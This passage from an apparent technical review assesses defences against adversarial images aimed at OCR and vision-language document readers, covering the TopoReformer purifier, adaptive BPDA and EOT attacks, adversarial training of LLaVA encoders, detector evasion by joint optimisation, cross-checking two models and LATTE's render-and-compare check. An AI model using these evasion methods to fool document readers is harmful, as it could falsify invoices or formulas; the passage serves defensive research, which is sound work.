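A learned purifier rebuilds the image with a neural network before it reaches the target model. Kumar and colleagues' TopoReformer is one of the few purifiers designed for OCR. They trained it only on clean images, so it doesn't depend on examples of a particular attack.

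The main part of the defence is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short latent vector and then reconstructs the image from it. The vector is meant to keep the character's shape and lose the attacker's changes. Kumar and colleagues add a condition from topology, the study of properties that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a shape is in one piece.

The method treats each image in a training batch as a point and links any two points closer together than some distance. As this distance grows, separate points join into groups. The distances at which groups merge describe the structure of the batch, and the latent vectors should have the same structure:

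$$L = L_{\text{rec}} + \lambda\left(\tfrac12\big\|A_X^{\pi_X} - A_Z^{\pi_X}\big\|^2 + \tfrac12\big\|A_Z^{\pi_Z} - A_X^{\pi_Z}\big\|^2\right).$$

Here $L_{\text{rec}}$ is the reconstruction error, $A_X$ contains the distances between images, and $A_Z$ contains the distances between their latent vectors. The selection $\pi_X$ picks out the pairs at which groups of images merge, and $\pi_Z$ does the same for the latent vectors. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the condition counts.

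Suppose a batch has three images, A, B and C, with distances of 1 between A and B, 4 between B and C, and 5 between A and C. A and B join at a distance of 1, and C joins them at 4 through B, so the distance between A and C doesn't matter. If the corresponding distances between their vectors are 2, 4 and 5, the same two pairs matter. Each half of the condition is then ½(1 − 2)² + ½(4 − 4)² = 0.5, so the total is 1.

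The loss in topological autoencoders uses distances between whole images. It keeps similar images close together but doesn't directly protect the hole in an "o" or the gap that distinguishes a "c" from an "o", although Kumar and colleagues write that these autoencoders preserve "stroke and loop continuity".

The reconstructed image goes to the reformer, a second autoencoder that adjusts it to suit the classifier. The reformer's loss combines three terms:

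- the squared difference from the first autoencoder's image;
- the classifier's error on the result;
- a penalty that keeps the reformer's own latent vectors close to a standard distribution.

Kumar and colleagues call the method model-agnostic, but the reformer's training loss includes the classifier's error, so a different classifier would need a newly trained reformer.

An auxiliary network also feeds the first autoencoder's latent vector into the reformer. In ordinary training, the reformer relied on the image and made little use of this vector. Kumar and colleagues therefore train the parts in stages, a method they call Freeze-Flow. They first train the topological autoencoder and fix its weights. They then freeze the reformer's encoder so that learning has to go through the auxiliary network. After a warm-up period, they train the reformer and the auxiliary network together.

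The table shows F1 scores, out of 100, on MNIST (handwritten digits) and EMNIST (handwritten letters) as each part of the defence is added. The attacks use the stronger of two settings.

| Defence | MNIST, Carlini–Wagner | EMNIST, Carlini–Wagner | MNIST, PGD | EMNIST, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.30 | 33.85 | 96.62 | 72.66 |
| Topological autoencoder | 48.51 | 27.71 | 96.68 | 86.77 |
| With the reformer | 67.93 | 49.16 | 96.93 | 89.51 |
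| With the auxiliary network | 72.41 | 63.92 | 97.62 | 82.75 |
| With the training order | 75.15 | 68.82 | 97.62 | 83.79 |

Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, the complete system recovered most of the digits and about two thirds of the letters. The topological autoencoder alone made letter recognition worse. The training order added 3 points on digits and 5 on letters.

The attack may have been weaker than it should have been. Carlini and Wagner fooled their digit classifier every time, but in this test the undefended letter classifier kept an F1 of about 34 even at the stronger setting.

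The PGD results on digits reveal little about the defence, because the attack hardly affected even the undefended classifier. Its larger budget was 0.01, or about 2.6 grey levels, which is 1/25 of the 0.25 that Goodfellow and colleagues used on digits. PGD did more damage on letters, and the purifier helped there. But the full system scored about 6 points lower than the version without the auxiliary network, even though that network had helped against the other attack.

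Accuracy on clean images was about 98% for digits and 94% for letters, so the purifier seems to cost little on these simple images.

### Adaptive attacks on TopoReformer

Kumar and colleagues also tested attacks designed to get around defences. These are the attack success rates:

| Attack | MNIST, no defence | MNIST, TopoReformer | EMNIST, no defence | EMNIST, TopoReformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
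| EOT | 99.05% | 9.19% | 97.73% | 28.32% |
| EOT and BPDA | 99.70% | 36.59% | 98.69% | 44.26% |
| BPDA | 99.60% | 81.14% | 95.30% | 84.46% |

BPDA alone broke the defence on more than four fifths of the images. Adding EOT more than halved the attack's success rate on digits, which is odd, because an attacker can always skip EOT's averaging and get the same result as BPDA alone. The combined attack was probably badly tuned, or the averaging forced it to find changes that worked under many conditions at once.

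Kumar and colleagues instead suggest that the topological condition makes the model stable overall, while BPDA exploits small-scale irregularities that the condition doesn't control. Even if they are right, an attacker will choose the method that works, so the defence is only as strong as its result against BPDA. The purifier consists entirely of neural networks, so an attacker with its weights should be able to compute gradients through the whole system without any stand-in. Kumar and colleagues report no PGD attack of this kind.

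### TopoReformer on whole words

The tests closest to real OCR used FAWA, the watermark attack by Chen and colleagues, on five word-recognition models. TopoReformer didn't work well on whole words, so Kumar and colleagues split each word into characters, purified each character separately and put the word back together. They left out the reformer to keep the system efficient.

| Reader | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, defended | Correct characters, no defence | Correct characters, defended |
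|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRNN | 100% | 78.8% | 48.1% | 71.0% |
| Rosetta | 99.8% | 44.1% | 69.7% | 86.0% |
| STAR-Net | 98.9% | 65.2% | 74.5% | 79.8% |
| RARE | 99.9% | 87.7% | 51.3% | 65.2% |
| TRBA | 99.8% | 60.8% | 46.7% | 80.3% |

The attack still produced its chosen text for 44% to 88% of the words, and some of the others were wrong in a different way. Even with 86% of characters correct, Rosetta would get fewer than half of five-letter words entirely right if the errors were independent.

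These images appear to target the undefended readers, so an adaptive attacker would probably do better. Some of the benefit may also come from splitting the words into letters and centring each one, which shifts the altered pixels within the reader's input. Kumar and colleagues don't report a test of this step without the autoencoder, which would separate the two effects. They also don't report accuracy on clean words.

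Cutting words into characters brings back a step that modern models that read whole lines avoid because it often goes wrong, especially when handwriting is joined or letters touch. Formulas would be even harder to cut up, because a root sign surrounds other symbols and a fraction bar stretches across several.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the reader itself. At each step, the developer attacks the current model and then trains it to give the right answer on the attacked image. In symbols, the aim is

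$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x', y)\Big],$$

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training, averaged over the images $x$ and correct outputs $y$. An attack with ten gradient steps makes each update roughly eleven times as expensive as usual. Because the defence is part of the model's weights, an ordinary white-box attack on the retrained model is already adaptive.

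Training a large vision-language model this way from scratch would be very expensive, so researchers usually retrain only the vision encoder and put it back into the model. Wang and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in LLaVA, all trained on the same captioned photographs with perturbations of up to 4/255.

TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images to category labels. FARE trains it to keep its output for an attacked image close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. DAFT, the paper's own method, uses a condition similar to FARE's and also requires the attacked image to match its caption better than the most similar wrong caption in the batch. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

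| Encoder | TextVQA, clean | TextVQA, 2/255 | TextVQA, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 45.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 76.7 | 7.7 |
| TeCoA | 17.0 | 8.5 | 6.2 | 61.4 | 38.3 |
| FARE | 26.4 | 12.6 | 9.4 | 67.6 | 40.2 |
| DAFT | 25.2 | 12.6 | 8.7 | 66.7 | 41.4 |

With DAFT, the model lost 44% of its accuracy on clean questions about text, compared with 13% on general questions about photographs. Under attack, it answered about one text question in eight correctly, compared with almost none without DAFT. DAFT did better than FARE on most of the attacked datasets, but not on TextVQA. Captions of everyday photographs rarely repeat the words on a sign, so training on them may do little to make the encoder preserve letters.

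The drop in accuracy needn't be so large, since LLaVA lost hardly any accuracy on clean text questions with the larger encoder that Malik and colleagues tested. The choice of encoder and training data therefore seems to matter more than small differences in the loss function.

Wang and colleagues tested photographs containing text, but no scanned pages or formulas. They also trained the encoder only against tiny changes spread over the image. The watermarks that defeated Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL2.5 changed pixels within the strokes by far more than 4 grey levels, so an encoder trained this way might not resist them.

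### Detectors and combined defences

A detector rejects a suspicious image instead of trying to read it correctly. For a payment system this may be enough, since a person can look at the rejected invoices. But a detector also rejects some legitimate pages, and it needs the same adaptive tests as any other defence.

Feature squeezing, a detector that He and colleagues attacked, combines two weak defences that should complement each other. Reducing the number of grey levels removes small changes to many pixels, and a median filter removes large changes to a few pixels. The classifier processes the original image and both cleaned versions, and the detector flags the image if the three sets of probabilities differ too much. Its developers reported an accuracy of 99.74% on a mixture of clean and attacked digits when the attackers didn't know about the detector.

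He and colleagues optimised the original image and its smoothed version together, and kept only results that stayed below the alarm threshold. They succeeded on every digit. The average change was 4.76, compared with 3.86 when rounding to black and white was the only defence.

They also combined three unrelated detectors for small photographs and rejected an image if any of the three flagged it. The attack still always worked, and the average change to the image rose only from 0.11 to 0.18. One reason is that the detectors shared weaknesses. Of the images made to evade one detector, 96% also evaded the weakest of the three, although only 21% of the images made to evade the weakest also evaded that detector.

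These experiments date from 2017 and use models that output a single label, so they don't rule out an effective combination of defences for documents. They do show that a defender can't add up the protection from each defence. If each of three detectors catches 80% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 0.8% of attacks get past all three. If all three miss the same images, 20% get past, and an adaptive attacker searches for those images.

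### Checking words, numbers and other readers

A spelling check can catch attacks that turn a word into nonsense, but not those that replace it with another valid word, such as an antonym. A language model might notice that a word doesn't fit the context, but it may also "correct" a rare name or a mistake the student actually made.

Numbers need different checks, such as adding up the lines of an invoice and comparing the result with the total. In one of Chen and Xu's demonstrations, the attack altered the revenue figures in a company's annual report. This check would have exposed it, because the revenues of the separate businesses then added up to far more than the company's total. A careful attacker would have to change several numbers consistently, which may be difficult against some models. On Donut, attacks with just two chosen answers almost always failed. But this kind of check isn't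 foolproof either, since some of the attacks on cheques made the figures and the words agree on a wrong amount.

Another option is to have two models read the page and compare their answers. Watermarks made for Qwen2.5-VL caused few more errors in InternVL2.5 than plain watermarks did, so comparing their answers would reveal most attacks aimed at Qwen2.5-VL. The models should have different designs, because two versions of LLaVA-1.6, for example, would often fail on the same attack, though not necessarily with the same wrong answer.

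Even if images made to fool one model rarely fool another, that doesn't protect against an attacker who has both models and optimises one image against both. He et al. attacked a defence that required a general digit classifier and a set of specialised ones to agree. Their attack made all the relevant classifiers choose the same wrong digit with high confidence, and it needed only 6% more change to the image than an equally confident attack on a single classifier. It is unknown whether two document models would be as easy to fool together.

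A second reader also raises false alarms. On clean DocVQA pages, Qwen2.5-VL's answers exactly matched the reference for 86.5% of questions and InternVL2.5's for 85.4%. If their errors were independent, at least one would miss on 26% of the questions. The two models probably miss many of the same questions, and some mismatches are only differences in wording, but a company could still have to check many legitimate invoices by hand.

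For page parsers, the second reader could be a layout detector. MinerU2.5 read attacked pages almost normally when it received the regions from the clean version of the page. A defender doesn't have the clean version. A detector with a different design might find regions that the attacked one misses, but this hasn't been tested.

### Checking a formula by printing it

Formula recognition allows a check that ordinary OCR lacks. Software can typeset the recognised LaTeX and compare the result with the input image. If the model has dropped a minus sign, the sign will be missing from the new image. Differences in the code that don't change how the formula looks won't affect the comparison.

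*LATTE* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) uses this method to correct ordinary recognition errors. A model drafts the LaTeX, a standard program typesets it, and the system compares the result with the input pixel by pixel. If the images match exactly, the system stops.

If the two images don't match, an algorithm treats each as a row of pixel columns, finds the smallest number of columns to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other, and marks the differences in colour. A second model uses the marked image to predict the first wrong token in the LaTeX, and a third rewrites the code from there. The system then typesets the new version and can repeat the process.

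On a test set of 10,072 printed formulas, 82.27% of the first versions matched the input exactly. One round of corrections raised this to 90.44%, and three rounds to 93.32%. One round also increased the average time per formula from 0.87 to 1.53 seconds. The model that looks for the wrong token found it 60.5% of the time. Tables were harder, with exact matches rising from 45.20% to 59.68% after three rounds.

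Jiang and colleagues didn't test LATTE against attacks, so these results don't show that it would withstand one. The comparison does make an attack harder, because the altered image has to look like the true formula to people while the software matches it to the false one.

Let $x$ be the original image, $x'$ the altered one and $r$ the image printed from the false LaTeX. Suppose the software accepts a difference of at most $\tau$, and the attacker changes the image by at most $\varepsilon$, both measured as $L_2$ distances. Then

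$$\|x - r\|_2 \;\le\; \|x - x'\|_2 + \|x' - r\|_2 \;\le\; \varepsilon + \tau.$$

The attack can therefore pass only if the rendered image of the false formula is within $\varepsilon + \tau$ of the true formula's image. Removing a minus sign 12 pixels wide and 2 pixels high deletes 24 black pixels, which changes the image by $\sqrt{24}$, or about 4.9. If $\varepsilon$ is 1 and $\tau$ is 2, the limit is 3, so this change would raise an alarm. Removing a decimal point of 2 by 2 pixels changes the image by only 2, so that attack might pass if the rest of the formula stayed in place.

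LATTE requires an exact match, so $\tau$ is 0. That works because its test images came from the same typesetting process that the system uses to check them. A scan never matches exactly. If 1,000 pixels along the edges of the symbols differ by a fifth of the full range, the distance is already about 6.3, which is more than deleting the whole minus sign would produce. $\tau$ would have to be at least that large to accept unaltered scans, and the check could then miss a deleted minus sign. A printed copy of a handwritten formula wouldn't come close to matching.

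The software could compare symbols instead of pixels, as CDM does. But CDM starts from the LaTeX code of both formulas, and the defender has only an image of one. Another model would have to find the symbols in that image, and the attacker could optimise the image against both models. The check also can't catch differences that don't print, such as the invisible characters that the backdoor in Calamari inserts.

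An adaptive attacker could also try to make LATTE's corrected formula wrong, because the models that find and rewrite the faulty code use an image computed from the attacked input. Sending every mismatch to a person instead would avoid this but require more manual work. The comparison should also use the sender's original, full-size image, because a resized copy may already show a different formula.
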